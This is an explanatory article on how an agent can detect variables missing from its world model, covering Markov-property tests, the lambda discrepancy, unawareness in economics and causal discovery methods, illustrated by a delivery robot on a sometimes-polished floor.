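# Detecting missing variables in an agent's world model

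## What does it mean for a world model to be missing a variable?

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a warehouse robot or a chess program. Many agents choose what to do by using a world model, an internal model of how their situation changes with or without their own actions, to predict and compare the results of different actions. A driver uses one when she brakes before a bend because she expects the car to skid otherwise. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living organisms hold "working models" of the physical world, on which they can try out an action before taking it.

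Every world model leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. The harmful ones are missing variables, which are factors that the model can't represent but that affect what happens or matter to the agent's goal. How an agent might discover a missing variable, and what it should do in the meantime, are questions for several fields, including reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards), causal inference (the study of what data can reveal about causes), economics and philosophy.

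*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, gives a core definition that is enough here: a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

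### States, actions and causes

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. The Markov decision process is the standard way to combine the two. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s, s′, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a function R(s, s′, a) for the reward for that step. For a lift, the state is its current floor and the calls waiting, the actions are moving up, moving down and opening the doors, and the reward falls with every second a passenger waits.

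The function P takes in the present state and the action and nothing earlier. This is a real assumption about the world, the Markov property: the present state and action carry all the information the past has about what comes next. In symbols,

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Snakes and ladders has the Markov property, since the counter's current square determines the odds of where it lands next, however it got there. Whether a process has the property depends on what the state includes. In chess, the state must include more than the arrangement of the pieces, because a king that has moved and come back can no longer castle.

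Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A bridge player, for example, sees her own hand but not her opponents'. A partially observable Markov decision process represents this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in, and updates it as observations arrive. Two different deals that look identical to the player are an example of aliasing. Her opponents' cards are a hidden variable rather than a missing one, because her model already includes them.

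A causal graph shows which variables act on which, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, Geiger and Pearl (2013) give the example of rain wetting the pavement and John slipping on it. Rain makes John slip only by wetting the pavement, so once we know whether the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't help us predict whether he slips. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). If the graph leaves out the pavement, the arrow runs straight from rain to John slipping.

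Intervening on a variable means setting its value instead of observing the value it takes by itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) illustrates this with a road that either rain or a sprinkler can make slippery. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off has reason to think the sky is cloudy, and so to expect rain, but they would learn nothing about the sky by turning the sprinkler off themselves.

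### The robot and the polished floor

Take a delivery robot that carries parcels down a corridor, and on each run drives either fast or slowly. The floor is polished half the time. It keeps its condition from one run to the next with probability 0.9, so a spell of polish or of dry floor lasts ten runs on average. Driving fast, the robot slips with probability 0.7 on a polished floor and 0.1 on a dry one. Its camera cannot tell the two floors apart, and its model has no variable for polish. In the true causal graph, arrows run to "slip" from both speed and polish; the robot's graph has only the arrow from speed. Over many fast runs the robot therefore records a single slip rate:

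0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

As a long-run average this is correct. There is no run on which it is the true probability.

Leaving out polish would do no harm if the floor never changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, a model of a gas grill that omits oxygen. The flame depends on oxygen, but the equations hold as long as there is enough of it. A model also doesn't need every variable that changes. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) tested learning programs on altered Atari games. When they hid the score and clock in Boxing, the average return of DreamerV3, a program that learns its own world model, rose slightly, from 84.2 to 86.9.

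Whether a variable counts as missing also depends on the task. If the robot must carry open pans of soup as well as parcels, it can no longer ignore small bumps. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) allows for this by letting the number of state variables grow from one task to the next. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a good model recovers all information about the state from the observations and can then serve any task. However, this includes only tasks defined within the given state space, which someone must first specify.

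### Four sources of a failed prediction

An unexpected slip can have any of four explanations.

| Source of the error | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| A variable the model includes but the agent cannot observe | The model has an entry for polish, but no sensor reads it. The robot holds a probability that the floor is polished and revises it after each run. |
| A variable the model lacks | The model has no entry for polish. Every fast run is the same gamble at 0.4. |
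| A law that has changed | The model includes polish, but the caretaker has switched to a slicker wax, and the slip rate on polished floor has gone from 0.7 to 0.9 for good. |
| Irreducible noise | The robot knows that the floor is polished and knows the right rate. It still cannot say which seven runs in ten will end in a slip. |

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes known unknowns, which are unobserved variables that the model represents, from unknown unknowns, which the model doesn't represent. In classical robotics, an engineer lists the state variables, so a variable that the sensors miss stays in the model with an uncertain value. A model that learns its state from camera images starts without such a list and may never represent a quantity that the images don't show.

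Kim and colleagues built an example of a missing variable with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With a model trained on ordinary camera images, the safety controller failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared images as well, it succeeded every time. This comparison doesn't show whether the controller failed because the robot couldn't observe the temperature or because its model couldn't represent it, since the infrared camera fixes both problems. A more informative test used infrared only in training, to shape what the model represents, and left the robot with its ordinary camera. Safety still improved, though the robot became more cautious. A learned model can also be missing only part of a variable. Kim and colleagues estimated that the encoded camera image held about 22% of the information about whether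 the wax had overheated, compared with 80% for infrared.

Barsainyan and colleagues use "missing state variables" in a different sense, to mean variables the agent can't observe, such as a ball that turns invisible in part of the screen. The agent's model may or may not still represent the ball there. Their formula for the variance of outcomes is useful in both cases. It splits the variance, given what the agent observes, into the average variance within each true state and the variance between the states' averages. If a slip counts as 1 and a safe run as 0, the variance of the robot's fast runs is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Of this, 0.15 is noise that remains even when the floor's condition is known (the average of 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.9). The other 0.09 comes from treating the two floor conditions as one.

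To the robot, all 0.24 is noise. The distinction between a missing variable and a changed law also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a caretaker starts to polish a corridor that had always been dry, and the slip rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.7. For a robot with no concept of polish, a law of its world has changed, while for a robot that has the concept, a familiar variable has taken a new value. A single slip fits all four explanations, and only a pattern over many runs can favour one.

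### Why ordinary uncertainty does not cover the gap

An agent's ordinary uncertainty about its model does not cover a missing variable such as polish. The agent divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses it has, and evidence only moves probability among them. Suppose the robot's hypotheses are all the constant slip rates between 0 and 1. After 10,000 fast runs, nearly all of its probability lies within one percentage point of the rate it has recorded. The robot is now very confident in a rate that is wrong on every run, because the true rate is 0.7 on some runs and 0.1 on others. None of its hypotheses allows the rate to vary, so no amount of data can lead it to the two different rates.

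The robot in the corridor can't assign a probability to the floor being polished, because its model doesn't include polish. A robot whose model included polish, but which had no sensor for it, would start with a probability of 0.5 that the floor is polished, and a single slip on a fast run would raise this to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.875.

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, start from this limit. They distinguish the true set of variables from the set the agent is aware of at a given time, and point out that the agent's observations may break the Markov property when the two sets differ. In their medical example, an agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful, a hypothesis the agent did not have.

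Economists call this condition unawareness. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An agent that gives polish a probability of one in a million is still aware of polish. In the usual mathematical model of knowledge, an event is a set of possible states, and an agent knows an event when it holds in every state the agent considers possible. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) showed that an agent in this model cannot be unaware of anything if a few plausible conditions hold. The conditions are that an agent unaware of something does not know it and does not know that it does not know it; that it is also unaware of being unaware of it; that it never knows that it is unaware of it; and that it knows whatever is true in every state.

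Now suppose the robot is unaware of polish. Then it is also unaware of being unaware of polish, so it does not know that the statement "the robot does not know that it is unaware of polish" is true. But that statement is true in every state, and the robot knows whatever is true in every state, so it must know the statement is true, which is a contradiction. One way to avoid this is to build the agent's possibilities from the concepts it has, and to keep them separate from the full set of ways the world might be. Steele and Stefánsson do this in *Beyond Uncertainty*.

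A missing variable is usually harder to notice than a missing state. Halpern and colleagues hold that not knowing all the states causes no major problems, because an agent that arrives in a new one can carry on with standard methods. That is reasonable for a robot that enters a room it has never seen. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish expansion, in which the agent adds a possibility outside all its old ones, from refinement, in which an old possibility splits into finer ones. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat expands her possibilities when it occurs to her that the landlord might sell, and refines them when she realises that interest rates might rise. Learning about the floor polish is a refinement, because it splits "driving fast down the corridor" in two, even though nothing in the corridor looks new.

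Steele and Stefánsson reject reserving some probability for "none of the above" as a general model of unawareness. To make sense of everything outside its list, the agent would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities, which it lacks. They accept that an agent may suspect it has left something out, and they allow a more modest entry for that suspicion. In the corridor, such an entry would help the robot little, because assigning 5% to "something else" doesn't specify a slip rate.

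A more practical proposal is to give the model unnamed hidden states and fit them to the data. Innes and Lascarides object that such states don't correspond to concepts the agent could use to explain a decision or ask an expert a question. This is a stronger objection to using the states for communication than to using them for prediction. A robot with one spare two-valued state could in principle learn how its slips cluster without learning that the state stands for polish.

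### What a missing variable can damage

The robot's predictions are wrong on every fast run, because it forecasts a slip with probability 0.4 when the true figure is 0.7 or 0.1. In practice, such errors can be lopsided. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model trained on camera images alone put the chance of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made that mistake once.

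The robot also chooses its actions badly. Because the corridor always looks the same, it settles on one speed, which is either too fast when the floor is polished or needlessly slow when it is dry. More planning does not help, because every plan uses the same model. Chu and colleagues therefore treat revising the model as a separate capability, to use when predictions keep failing in ways that re-planning cannot fix.

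Adding a missing variable to the model can make the agent's goal unclear. For example, an order to drive fast only in corridors that are not slippery becomes unclear if the new model gives the same corridor two slip rates instead of one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2018) calls the general problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent adopts a better model and its goal, defined in terms of the old model, may not be well defined in the new one.

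## What trace does a missing variable leave in the agent's history?

A variable that an agent cannot represent may still show up as a pattern over time. *Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (Drescher, 1980) used such a pattern in the design of a program that would learn about the world as infants do. The program's knowledge consists of schemas, which predict the result of an action in a certain context. One schema might predict that the hand will touch something when it moves forward. This works only if an object is there, and at first the program cannot represent an object it isn't touching, so the schema often fails. But objects tend to stay where they are, so after one success the next few attempts usually succeed too. If a schema is unreliable, no known condition makes it reliable, and its successes cluster in time, the program adds a "synthetic item" to stand for the unknown condition. At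 first, the item means only "whatever makes this schema work". *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (Drescher, 1987) reported a partial implementation.

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into the same problem about ten years later. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) introduced the term perceptual aliasing and showed that aliasing destabilised the learning algorithms of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) added a predictive model to keep track of things out of view. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993), the agent split an internal state in two only when the split helped it predict reward, so it used memory only for differences that affect the task.

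These methods needed a lot of training. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum instead kept the raw record of experience and looked up the past moments whose recent history best matched the present. In a simulated spacecraft docking task, this method learned a good policy in under 1,000 steps, while Chrisman's took almost 8,000. However, it could not tell whether two histories really led to different outcomes or only seemed to because of noise. McCallum (1995) added statistical tests for this in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*.

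### How past slips predict the next one

Later tests are based on comparing two predictions of what happens next, one made from the agent's present state and action and the other made with past observations added. If the Markov property holds, the two predictions are equally good. If the past observations improve the prediction, the agent's state is incomplete.

Suppose the delivery robot has just slipped on a fast run. The probability that the floor was polished on that run is 0.875. The floor keeps its condition with probability 0.9, so the probability that it is polished on the next run is

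0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8,

and the next fast run ends in a slip with probability

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

After a clean run, the probability that the floor was polished is only 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25. The same steps then give a probability of 0.3 that the floor is polished on the next run and 0.28 that the robot slips. The robot's model predicts a slip with probability 0.4 after either a slip or a clean run. This matches the overall slip rate, because 40% of runs follow a slip and 60% follow a clean run, and 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.4.

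The robot can find this gap without the concept of polish if it sorts its fast runs by how the previous run ended. With 100 fast runs on record, a gap of 0.30 is about three times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

The comparison has to cover everything in the agent's state, including its beliefs. If the robot's model had an entry for polish, its belief about the floor would already sum up the past slips. The model would then predict 0.58 and 0.28 without help from the robot's record. A hidden variable leaves an unexplained trace only when the model omits it or tracks it badly.

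### A missing variable with no trace in time

If the floor's condition on each run is independent of the last (a persistence of 0.5 instead of 0.9), a slip still makes it 87.5% likely that the floor was polished on that run. But the probability that it is polished on the next run is 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the next fast run slips with probability 0.4, the same as after a clean run. The robot's model now gives the best prediction possible from the record of past runs, although the floor matters as much as before and a polish sensor would be just as useful. No test based on the order of events can find polish here, though it might still be detectable as a hidden common cause if it also affected something else that the robot measures on the same run.

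The trace depends on whether the past helps predict the variable, which can happen even if the variable does not persist. If the floor's condition changed on nine runs out of ten, the slip probability would be 0.22 after a slip and 0.52 after a clean run. This trace is as strong as the original one, but Drescher's program would miss it because it requires successes to come in streaks. In 2004, Holmes and Isbell's *Schema Learning* dropped that requirement as too restrictive. Their program creates a synthetic item for any schema that is still unreliable after the search for known conditions ends, and it learns to predict the item's value from recent actions and their results. In a small simulated world called flip, its predictions were wrong 2% of the time, compared with 43% for Drescher's original version, which assumed that short-lived conditions would last longer than they did. However,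 the looser rule also creates an item for a schema that fails purely at random.

### The forward-backward test

Sorting runs into two piles is enough for a single yes-or-no outcome. With many continuous measurements, the past could matter in ways that no one would think to check. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed what they believed was the first valid statistical test of the Markov property for sequential decisions. It has four steps:

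1. Divide the recorded histories into groups and hold out one group at a time.
2. Train two predictors on the remaining groups. The forward learner predicts the next state from the present state and action, and the backward learner predicts the previous state and action from the present ones. Both actually predict many randomly chosen sine and cosine functions of these quantities, which lets the test pick up relationships of any shape.
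3. On the held-out group, multiply the forward learner's errors by the backward learner's errors and average the products. Under the Markov property, whatever the present fails to explain about the past is unrelated to whatever it fails to explain about the future, so the averages should be close to zero.
4. Take the largest average over all the functions and over several time gaps. If it exceeds a threshold computed by simulation, reject the Markov property.

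If the Markov property holds, the expected product is zero as long as either learner is correct, so errors in one of them have a limited effect. Shi and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, the rate of false alarms approaches the level the user sets, such as 5%. The proof assumes that both learners improve quickly enough with more data and that the agent chose its actions by a fixed rule based on its present state.

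The test can also estimate how much history an agent needs. The user adds one past step at a time to the state and stops when the test no longer rejects. If it keeps rejecting up to some limit, Shi and colleagues conclude that the problem is partially observed. A causal graph shows why the rejections can continue. Polish on one run causes slips on that run and makes polish more likely on later runs. This path from past to future bypasses the slips recorded in between, so in general no fixed number of past runs makes the state complete. For example, if the robot adds the outcome of its last run to its state, the run before that still matters. After a slip, the probability of another slip is 0.62 if the earlier run was also a slip and 0.52 if it was clean.

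Shi and colleagues tried the test on the tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears it at the correct door 70% of the time. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations for almost all settings. Once they added the tiger's true position to the state, the rejection rate fell to about 10%.

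They also applied the procedure to eight weeks of hourly data on blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values for states covering one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 the procedure stopped at four hours. Of the ten state lengths they tried, four hours also produced the insulin policy with the best estimated value. Still, failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that nothing is missing. With a threshold of 0.1, the search would have continued past four hours, and a trace that fades with time can become too weak to detect in data from six people.

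### The lambda discrepancy

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, look for the same failure in an agent's estimates of value, the total future reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. There are two basic ways to estimate value from experience. An agent can take the next reward and add its own estimate of the value of the situation that follows, which assumes that the situation as the agent sees it has the Markov property. Or it can average the total rewards that actually followed, which assumes nothing of the kind. A parameter λ runs from 0 for the first method to 1 for the second, with blends in between. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of λ:

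Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖.

Here Q lists the estimated value of each action under each observation, and the double bars stand for a weighted measure of the overall size of the differences.

The main example is a T-shaped maze. The first square is blue if the goal lies up at the far junction and red if it lies down, but the junction itself always looks the same. An agent that goes up two times out of three reaches the goal two-thirds of the time from blue and one-third of the time from red. With λ = 1, its estimates match these rates. With λ = 0, the estimates for both starts rely on a single value for the junction, which averages the two cases, so both starts seem to lead to the goal half the time.

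Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is exactly zero in every fully observed problem (Markov decision process) and almost always non-zero in a broad class of partially observed ones. If any policy based on the current observation alone produces a non-zero discrepancy, then all such policies do, except for a set of measure zero, so a policy picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The result doesn't guarantee that a revealing policy exists, and two kinds of problem go undetected.

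In one kind of problem, such as the corridor with persistence 0.5, the agent always enters the look-alike states in the same fixed proportions, whatever came before. Such a problem is equivalent to a fully observed one with an extra coin toss, so the history contains no trace of the missing variable. In the other kind, the history is useful, but the differences cancel out. In Allen and colleagues' Parity Check problem, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same colour family and down if they don't. Each observation alone has an expected return of zero, so the two estimates agree under every policy. Allen and colleagues suggest adding a little memory. In Parity Check, almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory produced a discrepancy.

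In the original corridor, with persistence 0.9, the missing variable also escapes detection at first. Every run looks the same to the robot, and if it always drives fast, both methods give the same value. Now suppose the robot remembers whether it slipped on its last run, and estimates how many more slips to expect after a slip than after a clean run, giving each later run 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The chance of slipping on the next run is 0.30 higher after a slip. With λ = 0, the robot treats the last outcome as the whole state, so it estimates that this gap shrinks to 0.09 and then 0.027, for a weighted total of 0.30 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.41. The gap actually shrinks only as fast as the floor changes, to 0.24 and then 0.19. With λ = 1, the total is therefore 0.30 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.07, and the difference between the two totals reveals the missing variable.

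The theorems apply to value estimates that have converged, and an agent that is still learning has only rough ones. Allen and colleagues nevertheless found the discrepancy useful during training. They trained an agent with memory to reduce the difference between its two value estimates. It outperformed a similar agent without this extra objective in all four large test problems, which included versions of Battleship and Pac-Man.

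### The Markov Violation Score

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for a measure of severity, where Shi and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no. The method has two stages. First, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. Then two linear models try to predict the forest's errors on later data, one from the present alone and the other from the present plus the two previous steps. If MSE_M and MSE_H are their mean squared errors, without and with history, the score is

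MVS = (MSE_M − MSE_H) / MSE_M,

with negative values set to zero. A score of 0 means that history didn't help, and a score of 1 that it removed all the remaining error. With plenty of data, the robot would score about 0.11 if it used its last two runs as history. That looks small for a variable that makes slips seven times as likely, but most of the robot's error is noise. Even perfect knowledge of the floor would remove only 0.09 of the variance of 0.24, for a score of 0.375.

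Mysore tested the score on agents trained in six simulated control tasks with up to three standard algorithms each (PPO, A2C and SAC), giving 16 task-algorithm pairs. After training, Mysore added noise to the recorded observations. Each noise value was α times the previous one plus a new random amount, and α took six values from 0 to 0.9. Ten repetitions of each combination made 960 runs. A working score should rise with α. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and α, which is 1 if the score always rises with α and −1 if it always falls.

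| Task (number of observed quantities) | PPO | A2C | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (3) | −0.76 | −0.28 | −0.76 |
| CartPole (4) | 0.55 | 0.45 | not tested |
| Acrobot (6) | −0.50 | −0.47 | not tested |
| Hopper (11) | −0.64 | 0.52 | −0.72 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d (17) | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.33 |

The score rose in seven pairs, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore attributes the falls to the first stage, where the forest is flexible enough to fit the noise along with the task's own dynamics. This leaves nothing for the second stage to find, and stronger noise is easier to fit. According to Mysore, this happens when there are few observed quantities and the trained agent moves in very regular ways. The number of quantities only partly explains the results, since the score worked in CartPole with four and fell in one Walker2d pair with 17. Part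 of the decline may also have a simpler cause, because this kind of noise itself has the Markov property, so observations that are mostly noise come close to having it again.

The falling scores matter because the noise harms performance. When Mysore trained agents with the noise from the start, 13 of the 16 pairs earned significantly less reward at α = 0.9 than without noise. The SAC agent in HalfCheetah earned −42, compared with 8,920 without noise. Some of this harm may come from the size of the noise, which also grows with α.

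In all these tests the violation was correlated noise that Mysore injected into the observations. Like a drifting sensor, the noise changes what the agent sees but not how the task works. In the only experiment that removed real variables, a small one, Mysore hid the two velocities in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The score was 0.42 for a trained agent and 0.002 for one that acted at random, compared with 0.000 for both when they could see everything. The trace therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the missing variable, and an agent could overlook a gap because of how it has been acting.

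### What the variable is, and whether memory is enough

None of these tests identifies the missing variable. Suppose there is no polish, but the robot's parcels come in heavy and light batches that last as long as the spells of polish did, and a heavy load affects slipping exactly as polish did. The record of slips would have the same statistics, with a 0.58 chance of a slip after a slip and 0.28 after a clean run. As Allen and colleagues put it, the discrepancy shows that an agent needs memory but not what it should remember.

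If an agent does better when given memory, that doesn't prove it was missing information. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared agents on control tasks with some of the measurements hidden. More often than not, agents with memory that saw only part of the state outperformed agents without memory that saw all of it. Something other than missing information must have held back the agents without memory, possibly the choice of network.

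Memory can fully compensate for a missing variable. When the velocities were hidden in Mysore's CartPole experiment, an agent without memory scored 43 out of 500, and one that also received the two previous observations scored 500. This is a favourable case, since the agent can infer velocity almost exactly from successive positions.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) found a case in which memory did not help. The agent controls a quantity it can see, while another that it can't see keeps pushing on the first. The best policy without memory has a control cost only 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's, but a standard learning method converges to a policy whose control cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy. The method attributes the hidden quantity's effects to the visible one, which distorts its value estimates.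 In experiments with neural networks, showing the agent the last 32 observations made almost no difference. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent looked further ahead before relying on its own estimates, cut the typical control cost from about 0.32 to 0.23, close to the best memoryless policy's 0.22. Gözel does not claim that memory is useless in general, and an earlier version of the code did show a benefit from it.

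Even an agent that uses its memory perfectly may do worse than one that can see the missing variable. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) proves that the agent loses nothing if one action is best in every hidden state that fits its history. If different hidden states each have a different best action, no policy based on history can match one that sees the full state. Suppose the robot should drive slowly on polish and fast on a dry floor, and the wrong speed wastes a minute. After a slip on a fast run, it should drive slowly, which still wastes 0.2 minutes on average because the floor may be dry. After a clean fast run, it should drive fast, which wastes 0.3 minutes on average. A longer memory would reduce these losses, but never below 0.1 minutes per run, because the floor changes between runs one time in ten.

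## What can correlations and experiments reveal about a hidden cause?

Even when the order of the robot's slips shows no sign of the polish, the polish may produce a correlation between two things the robot measures on the same run. Suppose the robot has a microphone, and its wheels squeak with probability 0.8 on a polished floor and 0.2 on a dry one. A squeak makes it 80% likely that the floor is polished, so a fast run with a squeak ends in a slip with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Without a squeak, the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The polish is the hidden common cause of squeaks and slips, and neither causes the other, so on a floor known to be polished the slip rate is 0.7 with or without a squeak.

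The robot has no concept of polish, so it finds only a correlation between squeaks and slips, which would look the same if squeaks caused slips or slips caused squeaks. More runs would not reveal the cause. Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a larger sample improves the estimate of the correlation but can't distinguish between explanations that predict exactly the same data.

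Selecting which records to keep can also create a correlation, a problem that *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects* raises for astronomy. Suppose a slip or a closed door can make the robot late, and it stores only its late runs. A late run with no closed door probably included a slip, so slips and closed doors correlate in the stored records even if they are unrelated across all runs.

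### Fast Causal Inference

Causal discovery tries to work out a causal graph from data. Many of its methods look for conditional independence, which holds between two variables when neither helps to predict the other once some further variables are known. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is a method of this kind that allows for common causes missing from the data. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, illustrate it with four measured variables and one hidden one. The corridor has the same structure if the robot sets its speed at random, someone oils its wheels on random days, and oil affects only the squeaking:

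speed → slip ← polish → squeak ← oil.

The robot records everything except the polish. FCI then proceeds as follows:

1. Link every pair of measured variables, without arrowheads.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, either on their own or given some of the others. Speed is independent of squeaks and of oil, and oil is independent of slips. The links that remain are speed–slip, slip–squeak and squeak–oil.
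3. Use speed to test whether slips cause squeaks. If they did, fast driving would lead to more slips and so to more squeaks. But speed and squeaks are independent, so slips do not cause squeaks.
4. Use oil to test whether squeaks cause slips. If they did, oiling the wheels would change the slip rate, which it doesn't.

Slips and squeaks remain correlated although neither causes the other, so they must have at least one hidden common cause. FCI marks this with a double-headed arrow but does not identify the cause. It also does not determine whether speed causes slips or merely shares another hidden cause with them. Glymour and colleagues say no method based only on conditional independence could settle that question in this case.

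Other patterns rule out a hidden common cause. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* describes the "Y" structure, in which two unrelated variables affect a third, which affects a fourth. Suppose speed and load weight both affect slips, and slips break eggs. If a hidden bump in the floor could both cause a slip and break eggs directly, a slip on a slow run would more often be due to a bump, so it would predict more broken eggs than a slip on a fast run. If speed and weight don't help predict breakages once we know whether the robot slipped, FCI rules out a hidden common cause of slips and breakages.

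These conclusions depend on two main assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that, once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph. It fails when effects cancel. If fast driving raised the slip rate by 0.2 but also switched on traction control that lowered it by 0.2, speed and slips would look unrelated, and FCI would remove a link that exists. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but control systems are designed to produce it. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so the heating may run far more on some days than others with no visible effect on the temperature.

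Even without exact cancellation, a weak correlation in a small sample is easily mistaken for none. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) notes that tests which hold many variables fixed have little power to detect a real dependence, and offers a faster variant of FCI that uses fewer tests and holds fewer variables fixed in each. According to Glymour and colleagues, methods of this type generally provide no error probabilities for a finite sample and no confidence intervals for the graph. A double-headed arrow is therefore a good reason to look for a hidden cause, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

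### One hidden factor behind four measurements

Conditional independence is less useful when the hidden factor affects everything the agent measures. Suppose the floor's slipperiness, H, varies by degree and affects four measurements, such as wheel spin, braking distance, steering drift and the loudness of the squeak. In the linear model that Ni uses, each measurement is

Xᵢ = λᵢH + εᵢ,

where λᵢ is the strength of the factor's effect and εᵢ is noise unrelated to H and to the other noise terms. All four measurements correlate, and knowing two of them does not remove the correlation between the other two. But the covariance of any two, cᵢⱼ, is λᵢλⱼVar(H), so

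c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃,

because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄Var(H)². These equalities are tetrad constraints. For strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a variance of 1, the products are 2 × 12, 3 × 8 and 4 × 6, all equal to 24. If a worn tyre also affected the first two measurements and added 1 to their covariance, the first product would rise to 3 × 12 = 36, and a single factor would no longer fit.

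The equalities would also hold if one of the four measurements caused the other three. The agent can check for this, because the other three would then be independent once that one was known. The argument also requires the effects to be linear. Recovering the hidden factor takes stronger assumptions than finding evidence that it exists.

### Why one set of records is rarely enough

An agent often has only records of one action and one outcome, and a suspicion that something affects both, which is less than these methods need. Suppose a human driver operates the robot, sees the polish and drives fast only on dry floors. The logs show a slip rate of 0.1 on fast runs. Fast driving may cause a slip one time in ten on any floor, or it may be much riskier on some floors, which the driver avoids. Both explanations fit the logs, however long the logs are.

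The ambiguity can remain even if the driver tries every speed on every floor. In Ni's linear example, X has an effect of strength b on Y, and a hidden H affects X and Y with strengths λ_X and λ_Y. A regression of Y on X then gives a slope of

b + λ_Xλ_Y Var(H) / Var(X).

A slope of 1 could mean that X has an effect of 1 and H contributes nothing, or that X has no effect and H accounts for the whole slope. If all the variables follow bell curves, the two cases can produce identical data. Other noise distributions can help distinguish them, but any conclusion then depends on assumptions about the noise.

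### Comparing several environments

Records from several places can reveal more than a larger set from one place. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2023) considers data from several environments, such as hospitals or schools, each with many records of a treatment T, an outcome Y and known common causes X. The paper assumes that the environments share one causal graph but differ in the details, and that these details vary independently of each other. In the corridor example, how often a building's floors are polished must be independent of how its drivers respond to polish.

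The test takes two different records, i and j, from each environment and checks whether

Tⱼ is independent of Yᵢ given Tᵢ, Xᵢ and Xⱼ.

Karlsson and Krijthe proved that, under their assumptions, the treatment and outcome have a hidden common cause exactly when the treatment in one record helps to predict the outcome in a second record, after accounting for the second record's treatment and the known common causes.

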